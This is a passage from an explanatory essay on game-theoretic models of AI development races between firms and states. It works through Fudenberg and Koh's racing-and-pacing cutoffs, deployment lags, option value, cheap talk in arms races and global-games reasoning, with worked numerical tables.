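The polls measure public concern, mostly in one country. They do not measure how a catastrophe compares with winning, which is what C represents, and they cannot show what leaders in Beijing think. Even if governments do worry more about losing control, they may also value victory more than before, which would lower C or raise W. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to saying that W equals 1, and describe an administration determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning.

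In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues' group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

Governments' actions are better evidence than polls, but they are hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously speak or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China under certain conditions, which a country fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. In the model, a state that holds back must expect a catastrophe to do great harm. A real state may hold back because it thinks superintelligence is science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues suspect many policymakers do. The model's threshold does not apply to such a state until it starts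 to take the technology seriously, and it may recognize the rewards of superintelligence before it recognizes the danger.

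## Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing

Roussel and colleagues let each side choose only between racing at full speed and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed between those extremes and change it at any moment. Their model also allows a direct comparison of the growth premium with the danger, because both are annual rates. The reference game required converting the premium to a total before comparing it with a catastrophe.

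### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. If time is measured in years, one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed v (g in the paper) between 0 and 1. Neither firm can change v.

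A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time while either firm is above the threshold, but not while both are at or below it. The hazard depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and it continues even if that firm stops developing. A firm that has overshot can become safe again only by waiting for the threshold to catch up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed v, which carries no risk.

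Each firm's annual profit is:

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. If two firms are tied, their profits grow at α − β a year when they race and at v × (α − β) when they pace. Development has no direct cost, and both firms discount future profits at rate r.

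### The premium that both firms share

The derivation is simplest when the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate n is then worth:

1 / (r + λ − n)

Each percentage point of hazard cancels one point of growth. For two tied firms on the threshold, the two joint options are worth:

- Both pace: 1 / (r − v(α − β))
- Both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

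Racing together is worth more when:

λ < (1 − v)(α − β)

The right-hand side, the difference between the two growth rates, is the growth premium that the firms earn by racing together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is below this joint premium, both firms prefer the race, and the game is a deadlock.

Permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. Its rival cannot reduce its profits more than by racing too. The firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, and it has no reason to accept less.

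When the hazard is at or above the joint premium, pacing can last. Fudenberg and Koh construct strategies in which tied firms on the threshold pace and a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If one firm speeds up, the other sees this at once and matches its speed, so the defector never builds a lead. The result is a joint race, which is worth no more to the defector than pacing. These strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and is a best reply from every position the firms could reach.

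### The premium of a firm that acts alone

Racing may also be self-sustaining. If a firm is tied with a rival that it expects to race whatever happens, slowing down does nothing for safety, because the rival will advance the frontier anyway. The same happens in the reference game when c2 equals c1.

A firm that is ahead has more influence, since it alone determines the risk until its rival catches up. If a leader on the threshold paces, its profits grow at vα − β without any hazard. If it races, they grow at α − β with a hazard of λ. It prefers to race as long as:

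λ ≤ (1 − v)α

This cutoff is also a growth premium, equal to what one firm gains by racing instead of pacing when its rival's speed stays the same. Above this private premium, a leader does better to slow down for a while, even though its rival narrows the gap, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

Together, the two premiums give the paper's main theorem:

| Hazard | Permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold | Racing from every position |
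|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| From (1 − v)(α − β) to (1 − v)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − v)α | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a joint race from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

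The bottom row needs some care, because two tied firms that were each certain the other would race forever would both keep racing at any hazard. But a firm that pauses gives its rival the lead, and at a high enough hazard the rival then has its own reason to slow down, which undermines that certainty. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in every equilibrium where firms reason this way, provided that r exceeds α and v exceeds one half.

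### Why quick reactions matter

In the middle range, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma if they could not react to each other. Suppose each must choose between racing and pacing and can never change its choice. The following payoffs, in multiples of the initial annual profit, are the author's own illustration, with α = 0.10, β = 0.04, v = 0.5 and r = 0.08.

| Hazard | Race alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pace alone (S) | Game with permanent choices |
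|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 20 | 25 | 11.1 | Deadlock |
| 4% | 25 | 20 | 16.7 | 9.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6% | 16.7 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.7 | Assurance game |

The payoff from racing alone, T, exceeds the payoff from mutual pacing, R, when the hazard is below the private premium, which is 5 per cent here. This is the reference game's condition for defection, b > c1, expressed in annual rates. When firms can see each other and react at once, no firm can race alone for long, so T no longer matters. Firms then compare only R with P, the payoff when all of them race, and pacing survives at hazards down to the joint premium of 3 per cent.

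At a hazard of 4 per cent, quick reactions turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. If both firms are racing, one can't move them both to pacing just by slowing down.

A leading firm may not lose much by trying to pace. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead is on the threshold, and the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs. If the leader paces while its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396. Racing throughout would have given it 0.3448, so the failed attempt lowers its payoff by about 1.5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, the payoff is 0.3699 if the rival joins it in pacing. Pacing at once is therefore better than racing for ever if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate.

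### Reading the hazard against the premium

The next table gives the cutoffs for three invented pairs of annual rates, all with v = 0.5.

| α | β | Joint growth, racing | Joint growth, pacing | Joint premium (lower cutoff) | Private premium (upper cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 4% | 26% | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| 20% | 14% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

At a hazard of 7 per cent, pacing is stable for the firms in the top row, while the firms in the second row choose to race. In the bottom row, pacing and racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other.

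The range of hazards in which the outcome depends on trust is (1 − v)β wide. That is 2 percentage points in the top two rows and 7 in the bottom one, where rivalry is much stronger. The top and bottom rows have the same joint premium, so firms in both can sustain pacing once the hazard reaches 3 per cent. But in the bottom row, racing is also self-sustaining until the hazard reaches 10 per cent.

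If α stays at 20 per cent and β rises from 4 to 14 per cent, the lower cutoff falls from 8 to 3 per cent and the upper cutoff stays at 10. Stronger rivalry makes a joint race less profitable because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's, so the firms share an interest in pacing at lower levels of danger. It does not make a leader more willing to slow down when its rival will not.

These hazards are large. A hazard of 3 per cent a year means a 26 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. A 10 per cent chance of disaster spread evenly over twenty years is only about 0.5 per cent a year, enough to offset a joint premium of half a point. But the disaster here is anything that permanently ends both firms' profits, so it could be more likely than human extinction.

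Sytsma's estimates allow a similar comparison for whole economies. If two countries would each grow 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points faster by adopting AI agents together, both would prefer to hold back only if the hazard from adoption exceeded 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year. Over a decade, that amounts to a 23 to 32 per cent chance of disaster. This comparison applies the logic of the lower cutoff and treats a country's income like a firm's profit.

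### Faster safety and more patient firms

Pacing gives up less growth if safety advances faster. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.8 in the top row of the table lowers one cutoff from 3 to 1.2 per cent and the other from 5 to 2 per cent. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall towards zero as v approaches 1.

This is less true when the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance above the threshold. Faster safety then also makes racing less dangerous, because the racers don't get as far ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the lost growth advantage outweighs the reduced danger, so faster safety still favours pacing, but it never eliminates the racing equilibrium. With the top row's rates and r at 8 per cent, racing at v = 0.5 can be an equilibrium if each unit of capability above the threshold adds at most about 1 percentage point to the annual hazard. As v approaches 1, that limit falls only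 to 0.2 points.

Patience matters for a similar reason. A race with a rising hazard is most dangerous in its later years, and an impatient firm gives those years little weight. Suppose each unit above the threshold adds 0.6 points of hazard, again with the top row's rates. The effective hazard is about 3.7 per cent for firms that discount at 8 per cent, which is enough to sustain pacing. For firms that discount at 12 per cent, it is about 2.8 per cent, just below the joint premium, so permanent pacing fails. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate has no effect on either cutoff.

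Firms can also start holding back too late. Two tied firms that have overshot the threshold must stop growing until the threshold catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With the top row's rates, a constant hazard of 4 per cent and r at 8 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.8 years. Since v is one half, firms that race for 2.8 years from the threshold face a wait of the same length. If they race any longer than that, both firms race for ever, even under the strategies built to sustain pacing.

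### Threats, and the limits of cooperation

Firms can also base their choices on past behaviour, as in the grim trigger that Abraham and colleagues analysed. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing for a much wider class of profit functions, provided that pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm and the hazard never exceeds (1 − v)α.

The limit on the hazard makes the threat credible, whereas Abraham and colleagues assumed it was. Under this limit, a firm loses more growth by slowing down than it gains in safety, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival from any position. If the hazard could go higher, a firm in the lead might prefer not to carry out the threat.

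The firms can sustain permanent pacing only if it is worth at least as much as racing at every capability they will reach, not only at today's. If they know that the premium will one day be large enough to make racing better for either of them, they cannot sustain permanent pacing now, even if the premium is still small.

When the hazard is below the joint premium, permanent pacing is impossible even with threats. Fudenberg and Koh prove the stronger result that the firms must race from the start in every equilibrium only if this also holds:

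r + effective hazard > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

The right-hand side is about 19 per cent for the top row of the table. At more ordinary discount rates, the proof does not rule out partial or temporary restraint.

Threats can also support cooperation that isn't safe. If r + λ is below α and a constant hazard lies between the two cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but they risk disaster. The bottom row's rates meet this condition with r at 8 per cent and a hazard of 4 per cent. Two firms that trust each other might therefore cooperate to share the profits of a dangerous race.

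### How long a firm can hide a new model

A firm may use a model internally before its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag of L years. A new model earns no profits, creates no risk and stays hidden from rivals until the firm deploys it. A firm that races in secret therefore builds a lead of (1 − v) × L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead while both race.

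The lag brings T back into the game. With a constant hazard, the value of defecting is:

T − (T − P) × e^(−L/T)

With no lag, this equals P, the value of a joint race. As the lag grows, it rises towards T, the value of racing alone for ever. Pacing survives only while the value of defecting is no greater than R, which gives the longest tolerable lag:

L* = T × ln((T − P) / (T − R))

At a hazard of 4 per cent in the earlier illustration, T is 25, R is 20 and P is 16.7, so L* is about 12.8 years. If the lag is longer than that, defection has a higher payoff than pacing, and the firms again face a prisoner's dilemma.

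The next table applies the paper's general formula to the two pairs of rates that have a joint premium of 3 points, with r at 8 per cent.

| Hazard | Longest lag, α = 10%, β = 4% | Longest lag, α = 20%, β = 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 1 year | 3 months |
| 3.5% | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 4% | 12.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 6% | Any | 9 years |

A few months of secrecy can break restraint when the hazard is only slightly above the joint premium, but restraint can survive years of secrecy when the hazard is well above it. The tolerable lag is shorter in the right-hand column because a hidden lead is worth more there. Once the effective hazard reaches the private premium, pacing survives any lag, since a firm would not gain from racing even if its rival never responded. If the effective hazard is below the joint premium, pacing fails at every lag.

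Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator working inside the company. They assume a hidden model creates no risk until its release, but they also cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the risks of agents that companies use internally. If such agents are dangerous, a hidden race exposes everyone to risk sooner, but it is also somewhat less tempting because the defector bears the risk before it earns the profit.

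### When stopping is permanent

The ability to start again is important for keeping pacing stable. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows what happens without it, using a model of two firms that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. In this model, the risk comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as its proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard. If profits take the same exponential form as before, that gain is α. In the earlier example with α at 10 per cent, a mutual stop therefore requires a hazard of at least 10 per cent, whereas reversible pacing requires only 3 per cent. The threshold is higher because a permanent stop gives up all further growth instead of half of it, and because a firm that has stopped can no longer punish its rival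 by racing.

If each firm is slow to detect that the other has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough and payoffs meet a further condition, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still go too far because each wants the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot is of the same order as the expected detection delay.

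Faster detection is not always better, though. When firms also suspect that a rival may never stop, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped, which can eliminate an equilibrium where both stop at once. But it also lets a firm that stops first show this to its rival sooner. Because of these opposing effects, Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping can become impossible as detection improves, then possible again as it improves further.

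### Where the model stops applying

The main theorem requires the discount rate to exceed α − β, the growth rate of profits in a joint race. Otherwise, a race without a disaster would have infinite value. At the 8 per cent discount rate Sytsma uses, joint growth must therefore stay below 8 per cent. The middle row of the table of rates, where joint growth is 26 per cent, applies only to firms that discount at more than 26 per cent.

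This excludes explosive growth with ordinary discounting. It also keeps the lower cutoff, (1 − v)(α − β), below (1 − v)r. With v at one half and r at 8 per cent, a hazard of 4 per cent is always enough to sustain pacing if firms can react at once. That reassuring result depends on the restriction on growth, so it does not apply to premiums that break it. Jones could include infinite consumption because his decision-maker values each extra unit of consumption less than the last, whereas these firms value every extra unit of profit equally.

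The premium in this model is also growth in profits, which may differ greatly from economic growth. If competition passes most of the benefits of AI to customers, the joint profit premium could be small while the gain to the country is large. Firms might then be willing to pace even though their governments would prefer to race. However, the firms in the model ignore every social loss except the end of their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

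Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. States can value security as well as income, and they may find it harder to see what a rival is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this second problem separately.

Even among firms, having more than two competitors could change the result. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In an illustrative scenario, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a measurement. A rule common to all three laboratories would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance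 to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

Acting alone looks more promising in a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if a firm credibly commits to safer, slower development, its competitors should slow down as well. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether a rival reciprocates in the middle range depends on which equilibrium the firms expect.

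The safety threshold is probably the hardest part of the model to apply. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where it is and that it rises at a constant speed, v, whatever they do. Real companies disagree about how capable a system can safely be, and they fund some of the research that would raise the limit. If work on the most capable systems also speeds up safety research, pacing could lower v, and firms would give up more growth by holding back. A pause that frees researchers and computing power for safety would raise v, and firms would give up less.

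## What uncertainty about growth does to restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how fast their profits will grow if they race and if they pace. Governments don't know this about AI, since published estimates of the growth premium range from 0.1 to 27 percentage points a year. A state may also expect to learn more by waiting, may not know how much its rival stands to gain, or may have an estimate that differs slightly from its rival's. Some of these uncertainties make restraint more likely and others make it less likely.

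### A gamble on growth

If AI is certain to add 5 percentage points a year to growth, the adopter's income after 20 years of continuous compounding is about 2.7 times what it would have been without AI. If AI instead has even odds of adding nothing or 10 points, the average premium is still 5 points, but income ends up either the same as without AI or 7.4 times as high, for an average of about 4.2 times. The average is higher under uncertainty because income rises exponentially with the growth rate, so gaining 5 points adds more income than losing 5 points takes away.

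In Sytsma's results for RAND, the mean premium of 3.8 points would make output about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, yet the average output ratio across his simulation runs is about 3.6. The average is higher because growth compounds, so runs with high premiums raise it disproportionately. Suppose nine runs in ten have a premium of 2.6 points, which is RAND's median, and the tenth has 14.6, so that the mean is still 3.8. Output is then 1.7 times as large in each of the nine runs and 18.5 times as large in the tenth. The average ratio is 3.4, and the tenth run accounts for more than half of it.

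The gamble's appeal to a state depends on how the state values income. The next table gives the certain premium that a state would value as much as an even chance of 0 or 10 points, judged by income at the end of each period.

| How the state values income | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts equally | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Every doubling counts equally (γ = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
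| Wellbeing has a ceiling (γ = 2) | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A state in the top row finds the gamble more tempting than a certain 5-point premium, and the difference grows the further ahead it looks. A state in the middle row, which has logarithmic utility, is indifferent between the two. A state with γ = 2 strongly prefers the certain premium.

These differences can change which game is being played. Under the simple conversion from growth to b, a certain premium of one point lasting ten years is worth 9.1, which makes the worked case (c1 = 10, c2 = 12, k = 8) an assurance game. A one-in-ten chance of 10 points, and no premium otherwise, has the same average but is worth 14.5, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Jones's method with γ = 2 gives the opposite result. A permanent premium of one point justifies a 1.5 per cent risk of extinction, while a one-in-ten chance of a permanent 10 points justifies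 only 0.5 per cent. If a lone adopter creates a 1 per cent risk of extinction, a state using this method would defect for the certain premium but not for the gamble.

The possibility that AI growth might be enormous is therefore a strong reason to race only for a state that places a high value on enormous wealth. A state seeking supremacy might, if it thinks it could dictate terms once it had five times its rival's income. A guaranteed growth premium of 5 percentage points would not get it there within 20 years, but the gamble would have a 50% chance of doing so.

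### Waiting to find out

Now suppose the state can wait briefly before choosing and learn whether b is 4 or 20, which are equally likely. Waiting reduces the gain by a tenth. If c1 = 10 and the rival holds back throughout, adopting at once yields 12 − 10 = 2 on average. If the state waits, it adopts only when b is 20, so it gets 18 − 10 = 8 half the time and nothing otherwise. This averages 4, so waiting is better.

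If the state already knew that b was 12, it would adopt at once, because waiting would lower its payoff from 2 to 0.8. Uncertainty about the premium therefore makes this state more willing to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

A country may learn little about the growth AI brings unless somebody uses it. One answer is to adopt it partially. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that gradual adoption is optimal when society can learn about a new technology while adopting it. Their result applies to a society choosing for itself, without a rival.

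If the rival is adopting now, the same state has no reason to wait. Its own adoption then adds only c2 − c1 = 2 to the risk, so it should adopt whether b is 4 or 20. Adopting at once improves its payoff by 10 on average, compared with 8.8 if it adopts later. Learning b first has no value because it would not change the decision. Two states that would both like to wait and learn more may therefore still need to trust each other to wait.

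### Whether a rival's speed makes the disaster irrelevant

Tan goes further and argues that waiting has effectively no value in a race to deploy AGI. The usual theory of investment under uncertainty recommends delay when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. Competition weakens the case for delay but does not always remove it. Tan cites work by Helen Weeds in which two firms both hold off if the technology is uncertain enough, even though each could beat the other to it. He thinks AGI is different because a follower suffers from the leader's mistakes as much as the leader does.

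His threshold for deployment is again V = I / (π × (1 − 2m)), where V is the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, m the follower's share and π the probability that it is safe. Each side's loss from a disaster, L, does not appear in the formula because the leader and the follower face it equally. This holds only if π is the same for both, meaning that if one side declines to deploy, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system.

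Tan's own account of safety suggests how to relax this. He assumes that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. Any delay therefore makes the eventual system safer. Let π′ be the probability of safety by the time the rival deploys. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following only when:

V > (I + (π′ − π) × L) / π

The size of the disaster now matters, and how much depends on how long the rival takes. The following thresholds assume that I = 10, that ten years of research have brought π to 0.8, and that V is fixed, with no discounting.

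| If one side waits, its rival deploys | Threshold, L = 100 | Threshold, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 year later | 16.2 | 49.7 |
| 5 years later | 26.3 | 151 |
| Never | 37.5 | 263 |

The top row is Tan's result, and the bottom row is the value above which deployment has a positive expected payoff. The range between them is his suicide region. If a rival would take even one more year, that region shrinks, and a larger disaster then makes a side more reluctant to deploy. Tan accepts this principle for nuclear weapons, where a state that doesn't strike first can keep the peace, so a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking.

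Uncertainty about growth has little effect on Tan's result. He lets V move randomly over time, as a share price does, but he compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so neither the trend nor the volatility of V affects either threshold. He does not price the option to wait, which he leaves for future research, so his model does not show that this option is worthless when the premium is uncertain.

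The danger can also speed up the race if each side thinks itself the safer developer. Suppose a side believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Following then exposes it to more danger than leading, and with L = 100 its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. With L = 1,000 it would deploy at any value of AGI. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. He therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, could make such developers hurry. By the same formula, a side that thought its rival safer would be slower to deploy. If it gave its own system a 0.75 probability of being safe and its rival's 0.8, its threshold would rise to 20 when L = 100.

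Monitoring can lengthen the wait before deployment. Tan expects that a leader that can verify its rival is years from deployment would go back to weighing costs and benefits. He also warns that, near the end, a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first.

### A rival that might always defect

Even a state that is willing to wait may worry about how much its rival stands to gain. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how this worry can spread until nobody restrains. Two states each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, a (c in the paper), but not the other's. The payoffs are:

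- If neither builds, each gets 0.
- If both build, each gets −a, using its own cost.
- If only one builds, it gets μ − a and the other gets −d.

A state gains a small advantage, μ, from being the only one armed. It suffers a loss, d, from being the only one unarmed, and d is larger than any possible cost of building. Almost every state would therefore prefer that nobody built. The exceptions are states whose cost is below μ, which build whatever their rival does. Baliga and Sjöström note that the hidden quantity could equally be a benefit, such as a growth premium that outsiders cannot observe.

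If a state thinks its rival will build with probability p, it should build when:

a < (1 − p) × μ + p × d

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with μ = 0.5 and d = 12. One state in twenty has a cost below 0.5 and always builds. Knowing this, a state with a cost below about 1.1 should build too, which raises the share that builds to 11 per cent. Building is then worthwhile for states with costs up to 1.7, which raises the share to 17 per cent. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 per cent. Two states with costs of 9 therefore both build, even though both would much prefer restraint and each can be 95 per cent sure that the other isn't the kind that always builds.

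The chain continues until every state builds if F(a) × d ≥ a for every possible cost a, where F(a) is the share of states with costs below a. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, even a tiny share of states that always build is enough to set off the whole chain. The condition fails when low-cost states are rare. For example, if costs followed a cubic curve, with one state in a thousand below 1 and one in eight below 5, the chain could stop almost immediately.

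Baliga and Sjöström's model assumes that every state wants to build if its rival does, which makes the result bleaker than it needs to be for AI. In the worked case of the reference game, a state with b below 2 restrains whatever its rival does, and the possibility of meeting such a state can stop the chain of adoption. Suppose each state's b is equally likely to be anywhere between 2.4 and 10.4. One state in twenty adopts whatever its rival does, and the chain continues until every state adopts. If the range is 0 to 10.5, about one in twenty still always adopts, but the chain stops when one in five has adopted. A small chance of a very tempted rival is therefore much less damaging if there is also a fair chance of a rival with little to gain.

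A state could also try telling its rival that it means no harm. The difficulty is that every state, whatever it intends, wants its rival to stay unarmed, so they all have a reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström find a way for unenforceable messages to work nonetheless. States with the lowest costs ("very tough") and those with the highest ("normal") say they are doves, and those in between ("fairly tough") say they are hawks. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

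- After two hawkish messages, neither state builds.
- After one of each, both build.
- After two dovish messages, normal states hold back and very tough states build.

A fairly tough state accepts more arms races in exchange for always knowing what its rival will do. A very tough state pretends to be a dove because that gives it the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. The messages help because they remove the fairly tough states from the group of self-declared doves. Without that middle group, fear can no longer spread step by step from the toughest states to the mildest, and normal states can risk trusting each other.

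In the example with evenly spread costs, the paper's formulas put the chance that neither state builds at zero without talk and 43 per cent with it. With talk, the chance is 63 per cent if only one state in a hundred always builds, and 85 per cent if one in a thousand does.

Some leaders who present themselves as doves are lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to keep the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, with no intention of respecting the treaty. Ronald Reagan, by contrast, took a hawkish line towards the Soviet Union and later reached successful arms control agreements with it. These cases fit the types in the model, but Baliga and Sjöström chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't test whether such messages usually work.

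Talk can help only while most states would rather restrain together than defect alone. If both states are known to have b above c1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and have no reason to act on reassuring messages. Talk also helps only if fear of a rival makes a state more aggressive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that fear has this effect when conflict does the states little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a more aggressive rival makes a state less inclined to fight, as in the game of chicken.

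### Openness about motives and about capability

In the 2004 model, the chain cannot start if one state's costs are common knowledge, even if the other's are hidden. A government therefore has a reason to publish what it expects to gain from AI, provided the figures are believable and show a modest gain.

Openness about capability is riskier. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner then uses the technology, and its level of safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would hit both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a safe winner is worth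 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the states.

Learning a rival's capability can make states more careful or less. If they turn out to be far apart, the one behind has little hope of winning, so the leader can be careful. If they turn out to be close, both cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero at a lead of 0.9, 50 per cent at 0.45 and 90 per cent at 0.09.

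Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capability is safer than knowing only one's own until decisiveness reaches 6, and riskier above that. At 6, a state that starts level with its rival and cuts its safety by 0.1 while the rival doesn't would win about 65 per cent of the time. States that don't know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would be worth it.

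The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false impression can intensify a race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. American officials privately believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues match this and three other episodes to their model's predictions, but they have only one episode for each combination of information and gap, so other explanations are easy to find.

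None of this is directly about the growth premium, but a rival's growth could still reveal its capability, since a country whose economy suddenly speeds up probably has AI that works. Accurate economic statistics might therefore make the race more dangerous if it is decisive and the two countries are close.

### Two slightly different estimates

Finally, suppose the premium b is the same for both states, but each has only its own estimate of it, with a small error. This is a global game, the kind of model that van Damme and Carlsson used to support risk dominance. In the reference game, this uncertainty means that restraint can survive a premium only up to c2/2, instead of up to c1.

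Suppose each state adopts if its estimate of b is above some cutoff and restrains if it is below. A state whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two choices, or the cutoff would be somewhere else. If it had no strong view about b beforehand, it thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it gives the rival an even chance of adopting. At those odds, a state is indifferent when b is at the risk-dominance threshold, b = c2/2, so the cutoff in the worked case is 6 instead of 10.

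Reasoning from the extreme cases rules out every other cutoff. A state with an estimate above 10 adopts regardless of what its rival does. A state with an estimate just under 10 also adopts, because it thinks its rival's estimate may well be above 10. The next table shows this reasoning when each estimate has a standard error of 1, using the method in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000).

| Round of reasoning | States certain to adopt | States certain to restrain |
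|---|---|---|
| Start | Above 10 | Below 2 |
| 1 | Above 8.6 | Below 3.4 |
| 2 | Above 7.8 | Below 4.2 |
| 3 | Above 7.2 | Below 4.8 |
| 4 | Above 6.9 | Below 5.1 |
| Limit | Above 6 | Below 6 |

If the true b is 8 and the errors are tiny, both states know that neither would gain by defecting from mutual restraint. They adopt anyway, and each ends up with −12 instead of 0. By the simple conversion, restraint can last only about six years under a one-point premium, instead of eleven.

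Because the cutoff doesn't depend on c1, evidence that a lone adopter would be more dangerous doesn't protect restraint unless it also raises the estimated total risk when both adopt. If c1 rose from 10 to 11 while c2 stayed at 12, the premium at which defection dominates would rise to 11, but the cutoff would still be 6. This result requires the second adopter to add less risk than the first, because if it adds more, the middle range is a game of chicken and the reasoning doesn't apply.

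The cutoff falls as the number of players grows. Morris and Shin show that, in a large group, a player at the cutoff should treat every possible share of adopters as equally likely. Applied to N firms in the reference game, this makes the cutoff equal to the average risk each adopter adds, which is the total risk if all N adopt, divided by N. For two firms, the cutoff is c2/2. If ten firms would together create a risk of 12, they hold back only while b is below 1.2, even if the first adopter alone would create a risk of 10.

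In this model, uncertainty about the premium can help or hurt restraint, depending on the premium's size. When both states know b exactly, and each knows that the other knows it, any value between 2 and 10 allows either mutual restraint or a race. Small private errors in their estimates rule out mutual restraint when b is between 6 and 10, but they also rule out a needless race when b is between 2 and 6. A trusted public estimate would make both outcomes possible again across the whole range. It could therefore help two states whose premium is above 6, if they also have some way to agree on restraint, and harm two states whose premium is below 6.

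The two states in this game estimate the same premium with some error, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's states have separate, unrelated costs. With separate costs, risk dominance does not determine the outcome. The two states with costs of 9 build even though restraint is risk-dominant for them. The cutoff of c2/2 is therefore a reasonable guide when states are mainly unsure how much AI will benefit any economy that adopts it. It is too optimistic about restraint when each state mainly doubts the other's motives and every plausible rival would adopt out of fear.

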